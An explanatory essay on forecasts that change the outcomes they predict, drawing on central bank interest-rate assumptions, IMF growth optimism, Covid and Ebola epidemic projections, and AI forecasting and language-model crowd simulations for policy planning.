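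Until August 2004 the Bank of England's forecasts assumed that its interest rate would stay constant, so its Monetary Policy Committee had to agree only on the current rate and didn't have to reveal its plans. But Woodford (2007), in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, points out that the forecasts often implied that the rate would change. In February 2004 the Bank set its rate at 4% and forecast that, if it stayed there, inflation would reach the 2% target in two years and then keep rising. Anyone who believed this should have expected the Bank to raise its rate within a year or so, and the forecast would then no longer apply.

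The Bank then switched to assuming the interest rates that traders expected. On that basis, the February 2004 forecast put inflation at only about 2% three years ahead, because traders expected rates to rise, as they did later that year. If such a forecast shows inflation above target, traders can infer that the Bank will probably raise its rate by more than they had expected.

Once traders act on that message, the market's path changes, but the published forecast still assumes the old one. According to an explainer in the Jersey Evening Post, such a forecast can make itself "immediately out of date". The Bank intends the forecast to be self-defeating, because it wants traders to change the path. But the forecast shows only that their path is wrong, not which path would bring inflation to 2%. Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*,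 describe a related circularity, in which central banks steer the economy by influencing market prices and also use those prices to decide where to steer.

Since 2005, Norway's central bank has published forecasts of the interest rates it will set, and Sweden's has done the same since 2007. This makes their inflation forecasts easier to interpret, because they are simply what the banks expect to happen. Both banks stress that their interest rate forecasts are not promises.

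People may still have good reason to doubt a central bank's announcement. The bank benefits when people expect strict policy, because they then ask for smaller increases in prices and wages. Once they have agreed on those prices and wages, the bank may prefer a lower interest rate than it announced. Woodford argues that this can happen even if the committee never makes a mistake or changes its goals, because it chooses the best path afresh each time.

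His remedy is a criterion that applies at every future date instead of only two years ahead. For example, the bank could accept inflation above target only while output is below its sustainable level, and keep the two gaps in a fixed proportion. If events turned out as expected, next year's committee would apply the same criterion and continue on the same path. Norway's bank came close to this in 2007 by publishing a chart of both gaps. Inflation was below the 2.5% target, output was above its sustainable level, and the bank forecast that both gaps would close at a similar rate over three years.

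In *Forward Guidance by Inflation-Targeting Central Banks*, Woodford (2013) concludes that a central bank must model its own future decisions to produce consistent forecasts. That seems logically right, but modelling those decisions is harder when a committee disagrees about what they should be.

### The Bank of England after the Bernanke review

In 2023, after inflation had risen far above its forecasts, the Bank of England asked Bernanke to review how it made and used them. He delivered 12 recommendations in April 2024, and the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all of them. He advised it to use scenarios more, to give less prominence to the central forecast based on the market's interest rates, and to drop its *fan chart*, which showed the range of likely outcomes as widening bands. He left open whether the committee should publish its own interest-rate path.

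In November 2025 the minutes of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee included new paragraphs by individual members (Davis 2025, *BoE Review*). In February 2026 the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) called its central forecast a "reasonable baseline" for how most of the committee saw the economy, and included scenarios beside it. In April, with war in the Middle East making energy prices very uncertain, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. The only other time in recent memory that it had published no central forecast was in May 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic.

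Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, defended the central forecast in a speech that June. In *Central reservations*, he argued that the Bank can't construct a scenario without first knowing what the scenario departs from (Taylor, 2026). To illustrate, he showed that the usual forecast, had the Bank made one in April, would have fallen between the two milder scenarios.

Taylor was much more critical of the market's interest-rate path. He said it had predicted rates very poorly over the past 20 years, and that using it left the audience with a "convoluted fixed-point problem". The path predicts poorly partly because traders want compensation for risk, which can push it above the rates they think most likely.

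This affected the inflation forecasts too. High interest rates should have brought forecast inflation below 2%, but the Bank's forecasts were close to 2%. Using one of the Bank's main models, Taylor showed that this was possible only if something unexplained kept raising demand. The extra demand did not appear, partly because households kept saving more than the Bank had predicted. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank repeatedly revised its inflation forecast down and its unemployment forecast up. Taylor's explanation is plausible, but a forecaster who was simply too optimistic about consumer spending would have made similar errors.

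He suggested that the Bank consider a path that its staff produce with a model, as Sweden's central bank does. He answered the objection that committee members would never agree on a path by saying that members of the Swedish and American committees disagree too. The Federal Reserve handles this by publishing each policymaker's preferred path separately. A staff path would remove the risk premium, but it wouldn't necessarily predict the decisions of a divided committee, and the Bank's committee split 5–4 in November 2025 and 6–3 in July 2026.

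So far the Bank of England has continued to base its forecasts on market interest rates. In July 2026 it brought back the central forecast, along with two scenarios, all using market rates from the 15 working days to 20 July. It also published the interest rates that some simple policy rules would produce. For the central forecast, these were close to market rates for a year and lower after that. For the more severe scenario, they were higher than market rates. The Bank warned readers not to treat these results as alternative paths for its own rate, because market rates include compensation for risk. In its November report, it added that the rules "do not translate mechanically" into decisions. Readers therefore have more information about how policy might respond to different events, but still no forecast of what the Bank will do.

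A good argument for using the market's path is that households already pay interest rates based on it. The committee raised its rate to 4% in November 2026, its first increase in more than three years. Pittaway (2026), in *Ignore the rate rise, worry about the forecast*, points out that traders had begun to expect higher rates when the war started in February, and that mortgage rates had risen by about one percentage point before the Bank acted. That added £140 a month to the payments of a typical first-time buyer with a £220,000 mortgage. Traders' forecasts of the Bank's decision had caused some of its effects in advance, which a forecast that ignored them would have missed.

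The Bank has also started to check its assumptions separately from its models. Its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, published in January 2026, reviewed the Bank's August 2021 forecast. Taylor says that changes in energy prices and other global factors explain much of the error at the peak of inflation in late 2022. Checking the assumptions separately tests the models more fairly than comparing the forecast with the outcome. But the forecast misled people who had used it to plan their budgets just as badly, whether the error came from the assumptions or the models.

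### IMF forecasts that encourage borrowing

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty and publishes growth forecasts for all its member countries. In one survey, 75% of national authorities agreed that these forecasts were valuable for making economic policy. An over-optimistic forecast might help a country by encouraging firms to invest, or harm it by encouraging people to borrow more than they can repay.

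Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, tried to find out which effect is stronger. They couldn't just check whether recessions followed over-optimistic forecasts, because a recession makes growth lower than expected, so the earlier forecast will look over-optimistic even if it did nothing to cause the recession.

Beaudry and Willems got round this by studying IMF mission chiefs, the officials who lead the teams that forecast each country's growth. The IMF regularly moves these officials between countries, and some are consistently more optimistic than others. Beaudry and Willems identified 705 mission chiefs who had served since 1990, 475 of whom had worked on more than one country. They measured the optimism a chief brought to a country using only that chief's forecasts for other countries. If a chief had worked on Albania, Rwanda and Thailand,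 for example, they used the forecasts for Albania and Thailand to measure the chief's optimism in Rwanda, so a recession in Rwanda couldn't affect the measure directly.

In their main estimate, overestimating average annual growth by one percentage point raised the probability of a recession three years later by about 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the full sample runs from roughly 3 to 15 points. Recessions, which they defined as years when output per person fell, occurred in 25.2% of cases. Over-optimism also made government debt crises more likely. *The downside of great expectations* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the version published that year, reports that the same overestimate lowered growth three years later by about one percentage point.

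After the IMF raised its growth forecast for a country, growth was higher for about two years but lower from the fourth year onwards. Debt seems to be the main reason. Private borrowing rose quickly, government debt grew faster from the second year, and investment fell as a share of the economy. An optimistic forecast may therefore raise growth at first but reduce it later. This part of the study is weaker evidence because it used all forecast changes, not only those due to a chief's temperament, so some of the early growth was probably growth the IMF had correctly foreseen. Portugal fits the pattern, though. In the early 2000s, before the financial crisis, its government and private sector borrowed heavily because they expected closer ties with the rest of Europe to bring growth.

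The study of mission chiefs found no significant effect in advanced economies, as one would expect if governments and banks there have many other forecasts to consult. Its estimates for emerging and developing countries are less reliable, because a chief's optimism about other countries predicted the forecasts less well there.

The 8-point estimate also relies on a second measure of optimism, the error in the IMF's forecast for the following year. Growth affects that error, so it is less clearly independent of later recessions than the first measure, a chief's record in other countries. In one of the four versions of the analysis, a standard statistical test rejected using the two measures together at the 5% level. Using only the chiefs' records gives larger effects, of 14 to 17 points in the full sample.

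Beaudry and Willems also assume that a mission chief's optimism affects a country only through the forecast. They find it hard to imagine that an official's personality could directly affect a whole economy. But mission chiefs also discuss policy with governments, and an optimistic one might encourage a finance minister to borrow more, whatever forecast the IMF publishes. The study's estimate would then include the effect of optimistic advice as well as optimistic forecasts.

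Between 1990 and 2016, the IMF's forecasts of the following year's growth were too high by an average of 0.58 percentage points. Countries had 1,094 recessions over that period, and the IMF forecast 258 of them a year ahead. It also forecast 198 recessions that never happened. Some of those forecasts were probably mistakes, but governments may have prevented some of the recessions by acting on the warning, and we can't tell how many from these totals.

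In later work with Ramzy Al-Amine, Willems found that excessive caution had a small positive effect, much smaller than the harm from over-optimism. He recommends basing plans on conservative growth forecasts, since a government can relax its budget more easily than it can cut it. Chile took a similar approach in the late 2000s by budgeting for a low copper price, which left it money to spend when the financial crisis came. A government can use a cautious assumption this way even if nobody believes it, but if the IMF deliberately published low forecasts, finance ministries would probably learn to adjust them upward.

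## Epidemic forecasts, and how to judge a forecast that was acted on

Epidemiologists publish many forecasts in the hope that people will prevent what they describe. When the predicted outcome doesn't happen, it is often hard to tell whether the forecast was mistaken or the warning worked, as with the IMF's forecasts of recessions that never came. The best-known epidemic example is Report 9, which Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020, a week before the UK's first Covid lockdown.

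### What Report 9 projected

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) simulated individual people in Great Britain and the United States catching the virus from each other at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. In the main version, each infected person initially passed the virus to 2.4 others on average. The report compared *mitigation*, which slows an epidemic, with *suppression*, which brings that average below one so that cases fall.

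| Scenario for Great Britain | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
| Best mitigation: home isolation of cases, quarantine for their households, distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Full suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone, school and university closures | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | Within capacity |

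The range for suppression depends on how long the government waits. The lowest figure is for a government that acts when hospitals diagnose 60 new critical care cases a week, and the highest is for one that waits until there are 400 a week. For the United States, the team projected 2.2 million deaths with no measures and 1.1 to 1.2 million with the best mitigation. The team concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", and warned that it might have to continue for 18 months or more, until there was a vaccine.

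### What the report changed

van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that Report 9 may have changed scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. They consider the first two effects well documented and the third more speculative.

The evidence that the Imperial team's modelling had an effect is strongest for policy. On 16 March the UK government abandoned its mitigation strategy, and over the following days it introduced almost all the measures the team had recommended. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had already informed policymaking in the preceding weeks. But they also wrote that, in the few days before their report, experience in Italy and the UK had shown that Covid patients would need about twice as many critical care beds as planners had assumed, and the National Health Service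 had become more certain of how many it could provide. Those two facts might have led ministers to change course even without a simulation. The modelling was clearly part of the decision, but nobody has shown that the decision would have been different without it.

The evidence on scientific advice comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who traced how the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) changed its approach in March 2020. At first SAGE listed measures that might serve various goals, without recommending a goal. By 9 March it was advising ministers to adopt some combination of measures to mitigate the epidemic. It first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it called for schools to close immediately. Birch suggests that some members may have first realised how far demand for critical care beds would exceed supply when they saw one of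 the paper's graphs. The change in SAGE's advice is well documented, but the graph's part in it is a guess, and van Basshuysen and colleagues themselves describe it only as possible.

The public heard the numbers. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, a critical account, says that Ferguson repeated death figures of this size in press interviews, and quotes a description of the briefing as "jaw-dropping". Fear could have changed behaviour even among people who were already following the rules. For most of the pandemic, Germany let a household meet one other person at a time. Someone could obey that rule by seeing a different friend every night or the same friend each time. Such choices matter because the Imperial model's results are especially sensitive to how far distancing measures reduce contact.

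People in many places reduced their contact with others before governments told them to. But van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have been reacting to the number of cases instead of to a model, and that it is hard to tell which.

Three studies of how people respond to information haven't settled this either, because none of them tested an epidemic forecast. In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, participants protected themselves against a virtual disease more often when the researchers reported that more people had it. *Skip the Trip* suggests that air travellers who gave up flights during the 2009 flu pandemic were responding to media attention, not to case numbers. *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* comes closer to the question, and found signs that an economic forecast can change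 people's decisions in a way that helps fulfil it. Researchers could test epidemic forecasts by showing different forecasts to randomly chosen people, as Westwood and colleagues did in their $1 voting game.

### Predictions and projections

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports that England had recorded 45,130 Covid deaths by 1 June 2020. Critics cited the Imperial model's figure of 510,000 deaths as proof that the model was wrong. Ferguson later said that half a million deaths was "never really going to happen" (quoted by White in *How models change the world*).

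Van Basshuysen and colleagues answer the critics by distinguishing a *prediction*, which is about what will happen, from a *projection*, or conditional forecast, which is about what would happen under stated assumptions. The figure of 510,000 deaths was a projection for a country where the government did nothing and nobody became more careful, which Ferguson and colleagues had called unlikely in the report. Once the government acted, the assumption no longer held, so the lower death toll can't refute the projection. Report 9 may have influenced which of its scenarios came closest to what happened, but that didn't make the others false.

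This is a good defence against an unfair test, but it also means that the 510,000 figure cannot be tested fairly. It also doesn't fully protect the scenarios for policies that governments did adopt, because those scenarios specified the government's measures but not how people would react voluntarily. If a frightening graph makes people more careful than the modellers assumed, even the projection for the adopted policy will be too high. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* calls this *forecast feedback*, because people's response to the forecast becomes part of the epidemic.

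*Performative paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) gives a similar example about a bank. Suppose an economist correctly projects that a run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. If the economist repeats this often enough to make customers nervous, withdrawals by 5% may be enough to start one. The original projection would then be false because people had heard it.

Confusing projections with predictions may also have done harm later in 2020. That autumn, SAGE called with increasing urgency for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, again on the basis of modelling, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the controversy over Report 9 may have made ministers more reluctant. This is conjecture, and ministers also had economic reasons to refuse. But if it is right, SAGE's warning persuaded ministers less partly because people had compared the death toll with the wrong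 scenario in Report 9.

### The Ebola projections of 2014

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that without further measures or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would report about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015. Including unreported cases, the total would be 1.4 million. The CDC also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by that date if about 70% of patients received care in places where they were unlikely to infect others.

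The whole West African epidemic, including Guinea, eventually reached about 28,600 reported cases and 11,310 deaths. The fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000 reported cases, not the 1.4 million that critics often use, because the larger figure included unreported cases. The projection was still about 19 times the reported total, but as with Report 9, it described a situation that the CDC was trying to prevent.

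The CDC's projections probably helped to raise the more than $3.5 billion in aid that went to the affected countries. But some of the response came before the CDC published them. The UN Security Council declared the epidemic a threat to international peace five days earlier, on 18 September, although officials may already have seen the projections.

It is harder to say how much the projections helped end the epidemic. Communities changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and new cases fell sooner than planners had expected. Many of the hospital beds that donors had paid for were no longer needed by the time they were ready. The alarm also encouraged governments to enforce quarantines, which in some places cut people off from food and medicine. A forecast can therefore affect budgets and policing much more than it affects the disease.

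### Comparing forecasts with what happened

The simplest fair test of a set of projections is to compare the outcome with the scenario closest to what people did. For Report 9, that scenario is full suppression, for which it projected 8,700 to 39,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years. England alone had more than 45,000 deaths within ten weeks of the lockdown. By this test Report 9 was too optimistic, though its critics usually say it was too pessimistic.

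The government may have acted later than the scenario assumed, and the virus may have spread faster. If each infected person initially infected 2.6 others instead of 2.4, the top of the report's range rises from 39,000 deaths to 48,000. But the real lockdown also kept many people from going to work, which made it stricter than any of the scenarios and should have led to fewer deaths than projected.

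This test still doesn't fully meet a minister's needs, because a model can accurately project deaths under the chosen policy but badly misjudge how much difference the policy makes. Suppose closing a city's schools would cut deaths from 1,400 to 1,100. One model projects 1,000 deaths with the schools open and 700 with them closed. Another projects 1,150 and 1,100. The city closes its schools and 1,100 people die. The second model's projection matches the death toll exactly, and the first model's is 400 too low. But the first model correctly estimated that closing the schools would save 300 lives. The second estimated only 50, which might have persuaded the city to keep them open.

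*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) screened 386 Covid models and compared the seven that covered many countries and kept a public record of past forecasts. For forecasts made in October 2020, the typical error in total deaths grew from 1% after one week to 27% after twelve. Some models, including a later one from Imperial, tended to overestimate the spread of the virus even in the first four weeks of their forecasts. Friedman and colleagues think this is because exponential growth seldom lasts once people and governments react to it. Several of them belonged to a group whose own model did well in the comparison, but they published their data and code so that others could check the results.

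They tested only each group's main forecast. They write that when a group also projects the effects of different policies, errors in the main forecast matter less than errors in the predicted difference between policies. They call that difference extremely challenging to evaluate, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens. They advise looking at projections from several groups, especially those whose main forecasts have been reasonably accurate. That is probably the best available guide, but the second school model would have passed the same test.

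Estimates of how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented in England show how uncertain such estimates can be. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the UK's official Covid inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing* used simulations to estimate that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June. The estimates differ by about 11,000 deaths, even though they address almost the same question and the researchers knew how the first wave had turned out.

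### Can a forecast succeed by being wrong?

Van Basshuysen and colleagues propose judging a forecast by whether it changed events for the better, as well as by its accuracy. They compare the modeller to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and starts to exercise. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody calls the doctor incompetent for failing to say exactly when he would have died. The proposal fills a gap, because we can't tell from a forecast's accuracy and calibration whether it was useful, as the intensive-care ward example showed.

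The obvious objection is that, as Ortmann points out, defenders of a bad model can always argue that it would have been right if people hadn't reacted. A forecaster who predicted a million deaths from a harmless virus could point to the empty hospitals as evidence that the warning had worked, just as Merton's prophet could point to the closed bank.

But a forecast meets this standard only if people acted because of it and their actions improved the outcome, so the absence of a disaster isn't enough. The million-death warning fails the second condition, because places that ignored it fared just as well. There is reasonable evidence that Report 9 met the first condition, at least for policy. On the second, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to impose the March lockdown, and found that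 the loss of life without it would have been unacceptable.

Any such finding depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so it matters who makes the estimate. *The coronavirus response* notes that the Imperial team also calculated how many deaths the measures had averted in 11 European countries. If the same modellers issue a warning and then estimate how many lives it saved, one mistaken assumption about the virus could inflate both the predicted deaths and the estimate of lives saved. Estimates by other groups, or comparisons between places that acted at different times, are better evidence.

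Even a well-documented success doesn't show that a forecast was sound, because a lie can have the same effect as an honest warning. Van Basshuysen and colleagues therefore want modellers to consider a forecast's effects only when they evaluate it afterwards. They call it "wishful modelling" to consider those effects when building a model or deciding whether to use it.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, whose reply Ortmann discusses, think this still concedes too much, because changing events is never a legitimate purpose for a model. They argue that lockdowns have harms as well as benefits, and that modellers who publish an unlikely worst case to frighten people into accepting a lockdown are substituting their own judgement of those harms for the public's. They add that reasonable people disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the harms, so what one person calls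 a model's success another may call its greatest harm. This seems right, because even if researchers can show that a forecast reduced Covid deaths, whether it made things better overall also depends on how people value what they gave up.

#### Khosrowi's rule for modellers

Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, returned to the problem in "Managing Performative Models" (2023), which Ortmann examines in detail. One option is to include the public's response in the model, as Grunberg and Modigliani did for prices. Khosrowi accepts that this can improve predictions, but argues that it doesn't relieve modellers of responsibility. If different models would lead to different outcomes, choosing the most accurate one still means choosing between outcomes.

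Khosrowi proposes a rule called *orthogonality*, which says modellers should make choices they would still make if they changed their minds about which outcomes are desirable. An epidemiologist who favours strict measures should therefore assume the same infection rate as one who favours mild measures. He thinks institutions could help by separating the people who build models from those who make decisions, but he presents the rule as an aspiration more than a complete solution.

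Ortmann objects that the rule requires scientists who can foresee the effects of their work to behave as if they couldn't, and that putting accuracy before consequences is itself a value judgement. He also finds the doctor a strange example for people who want to consider effects only afterwards, since a doctor gives such a warning to change what the patient does.

Ortmann himself thinks influence is acceptable when it is open and somebody has authorised it. For example, patients expect doctors to try to change their habits, and governments hire economists to design auctions that make bidders behave in certain ways. *Austinian model evaluation* (van Basshuysen, 2023) also argues that changing the world can be a legitimate purpose for some models, and its main example is the design of mechanisms such as these auctions. Ortmann goes further and would sometimes allow unauthorised influence,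 when every available model would affect the outcome. If a model in which countries never cooperate on climate change discourages them from trying, he thinks scholars may prefer a more hopeful one that fits the evidence equally well.

Khosrowi's rule suits cases like Report 9, where modellers can give figures for several policies and leave the choice to ministers. It can't help the newspaper choose among its three correct forecasts of a bank run, because an editor who ignores the consequences has no reason to prefer one over another. It is better to choose one openly than to accept whichever number the model happens to produce.

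### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

The economist Alex Tabarrok has described how this problem affects politicians. If a government heeds a warning and prevents a disaster, voters see the cost of the precautions but not the harm they avoided. The warning looks mistaken and the money wasted, so a politician who expects this reaction may spend too little on prevention.

Politicians also face pressure to act, because they can lose office if they ignore a warning and a disaster follows. Which pressure is stronger depends largely on how soon the disaster is likely to happen. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a politician who does nothing has about a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without it. In March 2020, by contrast, ministers could expect hospitals to fill within weeks. Tabarrok's argument therefore applies better to stockpiles and hospital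 capacity, which governments need to pay for years ahead, than to lockdowns in the middle of an epidemic.

Governments can more easily defend precautions that are useful even if no pandemic comes. Better ventilation in schools, for example, also reduces colds, which parents may appreciate. Governments can also borrow to pay for precautions, as they do for bridges, so that the people who benefit later share the cost. But borrowing makes it easier to overspend, and interest groups that sell the precautions have an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

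Forecasters can help by stating in advance what they expect both with and without a precaution, so that people can check the forecast for whichever course is taken. After a flood, people can see how high the water rose against the flood wall and work out which streets it would have reached without the wall. An epidemic leaves no such evidence, and neighbouring countries are an imperfect comparison because infections cross borders. Report 9, by Ferguson and colleagues, forecast 510,000 deaths with no measures and 8,700 to 39,000 with full suppression, but the argument about it has mostly been about the first figure.

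## AI simulations shown to policymakers

The simulated people in Report 9 followed fixed rules about how often they met others. In newer simulations, a language model decides what each person does, so an official can type an announcement and see how the simulated people respond to its wording. Officials can also ask a language model directly what a policy will achieve. Researchers have tested these direct forecasts much more thoroughly than the simulations.

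### How accurate AI forecasts are

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans economists had filed for their trials and asked how large each effect would be. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only studies whose results first came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. If half the people in a trial have jobs, that equals an error of about 2.7 percentage points in the effect on employment.

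Many of the effects were small, which makes a small error less impressive. But always guessing the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. GPT-6 Astra's average squared error, which penalises large misses, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that guess and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models' stated uncertainty was also about right. For five of the six models, the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 75% to 83%.

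Human experts are a weaker alternative to AI models than they might seem. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) collected 53,298 forecasts of research results and found that people overestimate effects on average, though their average forecast is still informative. But Vivalt's sample probably favours the models. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans survived matching and checking. Longer plans also tended to go with better forecasts, and a minister with a new idea may have only a one-page description to give the model.

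On questions about world events, the best AI systems now score about as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that gives 100 points to a forecaster who is always certain and right, and 50 to one who always says 50%. In July 2026 it published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the best AI systems scored 68.8, superforecasters 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8.

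Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the two groups answered different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is reasonable, and the institute warns that its own adjustment for difficulty gets less reliable over time. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by giving professionals and bots the same questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals won the first four rounds by a large margin, but their lead had almost disappeared by the fifth, in spring 2026. Some of the skill measured on ForecastBench may come from the market prices supplied with its prediction-market questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster, human or AI, had clearly beaten those prices.

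None of these tests involves an audience that acts on the forecast. Vivalt's models made their forecasts after the trials had ended, and governments don't call elections because of ForecastBench entries. The scores measure the accuracy of what Grunberg and Modigliani called private prediction. They don't show how accurate a model's forecast for a job programme would be if a ministry published it and employers and jobseekers read it.

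### How a simulated crowd produces a preview

Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf*, describe a system they developed with a university's emergency planners. It simulates 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony and produces a preview as follows:

1. The researchers give each simulated person a persona and put people who came together into families and other groups, using the planners' knowledge of the crowd.
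2. A planner adds a threat, such as a fire or a gunman, to a map of the stadium, writes an announcement, and places staff, barriers and exits.
3. For each person, the program describes the nearby crowd, threats and exits and any recent messages from the group. A small language model reads this and returns a destination, a reason for choosing it and sometimes a message to the group.
4. Ordinary code moves everyone forward by two or three seconds, slows people in dense crowds, and works out who is injured or killed.
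5. The program repeats the last two steps, consulting the language model again only for people whose situation has changed. A standard run has 150 rounds, most of which take about a second.
6. The planner sees how many people got out and where crowds formed, and can question any simulated person, rewind the run or try a different plan.

Many of the numbers used in step 4 come from published research on fires and crowds, but others are guesses. For example, the researchers assume that a simulated person has a 50% chance of reacting to a nearby coordinator. That assumption matters a good deal to a planner deciding where to put coordinators.

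In *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a "policy" is a social media platform's rule for choosing what users see. *PolicySim* trains a small language model on Twitter data to imitate users who post, reply and follow each other. An algorithm chooses which posts to show each simulated user and adjusts its choices based on their reactions. In the simulation, it raised the share of interactions between people with opposing views from 4% to 56%, while a measure of toxic language fell from 0.056 to 0.039. The trained model matched real users' actions about 66% of the time, so these gains might be much smaller on a real platform. The reported experiments involved no policymakers.

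### What emergency planners did with the output

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes an earlier 16-month collaboration between three of the same researchers and a university's emergency planners. The first simulation showed 100 students spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The planners cared about the problem but couldn't check the output against anything, so the researchers switched to simulating the graduation ceremony, which the planners could watch every year.

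By April 2025 the simulation had 3,000 simulated people and showed that congestion built up well before the crowd reached the exits. The planners used recordings of it to train volunteer coordinators. When the researchers watched the real ceremony in May, they found that they had left out more than half the crowd. Students went looking for their families, and the worst congestion was near the family seats. A new version with nearly 13,000 people included the families, and the planners judged that it matched their experience of how the stadium empties.

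That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers had changed the model after seeing the event. The simulation may also have influenced the event, if trained coordinators stood where the recordings had shown congestion and so changed the crowd movements that the researchers later used to check the model. This effect was probably small at a routine ceremony, but it would be larger if the training worked well.

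In August the team used the new version to compare plans for severe weather. In the simulation, opening an extra exit in the northwest corner cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving coordinators made little difference. The planners adopted proposals to train coordinators to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones and to use different procedures for different kinds of emergency. The proposal for an extra exit went to a feasibility review. Nobody has tested whether any of these changes makes an evacuation safer.

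Five planners later tried WhatIf. One noticed that during a simulated shooting, people with mobility problems crossed the whole stadium to reach the only suitable exit. The team had not discussed this problem in earlier exercises. The planners also debated whether to make any announcement while a gunman was active.

The planners also found faults in the simulation. Simulated people gathered in orderly groups and agreed on a destination before running from the gunman, and their answers to questions were suspiciously alike. The study had no comparison group, so the planners might have noticed the exit problem just as quickly with a paper map. Li and colleagues say that WhatIf isn't meant to produce calibrated forecasts or final recommendations, but a planner who prefers one plan because fewer simulated people die is using it as a forecast.

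### Do the simulated people know about the preview?

The simulated people in WhatIf know about the announcement, the threat and the people around them, but they haven't read a forecast of their own evacuation. This omission is harmless as long as only the planners see the forecast. They respond by changing the plan and running the simulation again. Once they stop making changes, the last run simulates the plan they intend to use, so the simulation doesn't need to include officials who have read the forecast.

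Some other simulations include the decision-maker. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026), a language model sets policy in six economies simulated with DSGE models, a type many central banks use. It sees the result of each action before choosing the next. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a simulated planner sets taxes, simulated workers adjust, and regular votes can replace the planner. The paper presents the votes as a way to reduce the problem Lucas described, because the rules can change along with the economy.

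These systems model reactions to a policy, but people can also react to a forecast of what the policy will do. No published system seems to show its simulated public the forecast that the real public will read. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, acknowledges that its predictions could be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. It suggests wording them as conditional forecasts and showing several scenarios side by side. That would help readers who might otherwise treat a gloomy forecast as inevitable, but it wouldn't tell the forecaster how readers will respond.

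Suppose the university opens the northwest exit and prints a forecast of how many people will use it in the ceremony programme. Without a printed forecast, people expect 40% of the crowd to leave that way, and 60% actually do. Each point by which the forecast exceeds 40% puts off half a percent of the crowd. If p is the published percentage, the share who use the exit is

R(p) = 60 − 0.5(p − 40)

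The university could run the simulation in three ways.

| Treatment of the preview | Published forecast | Share who use the exit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the simulation | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Show simulated people the 60% forecast once | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Repeat until the result settles | 53.3% | 53.3% | None |

In the third method, the computer shows the simulated crowd a draft forecast, uses the result as the next draft, and repeats the process. The drafts (60%, 50%, 55%, 52.5% and so on) approach 53.3%. They settle because each change in the draft causes a smaller change in the result.

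If the reaction were three times as strong, showing the preview once would be worse than leaving it out. The university would publish 30% instead of 60%, and 75% of the crowd would use the exit, an error of 45 points instead of 30. Repeating the preview would also fail, because the drafts would go from 60% to 30%, 75%, 7.5% and 100%, then alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

A forecast of 48% would still be correct in this case, and the computer can find it by moving each draft only halfway towards the latest result. The drafts are then 60%, 45%, 48.75% and 47.8%, and only simulated people see them. A forecaster working with the real public could also make smaller corrections, but would have to publish each mistaken draft and wait for another ceremony.

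Adjusting the forecast in smaller steps doesn't help if officials react abruptly, as the water company did with its hose ban. If the university diverted people whenever the forecast for the exit reached 50%, cutting the share who used it from 60% to 30%, the half-step method's forecasts would end up alternating between about 40% and 50%. Two conditional forecasts, one with the diversion and one without, would work better here too.

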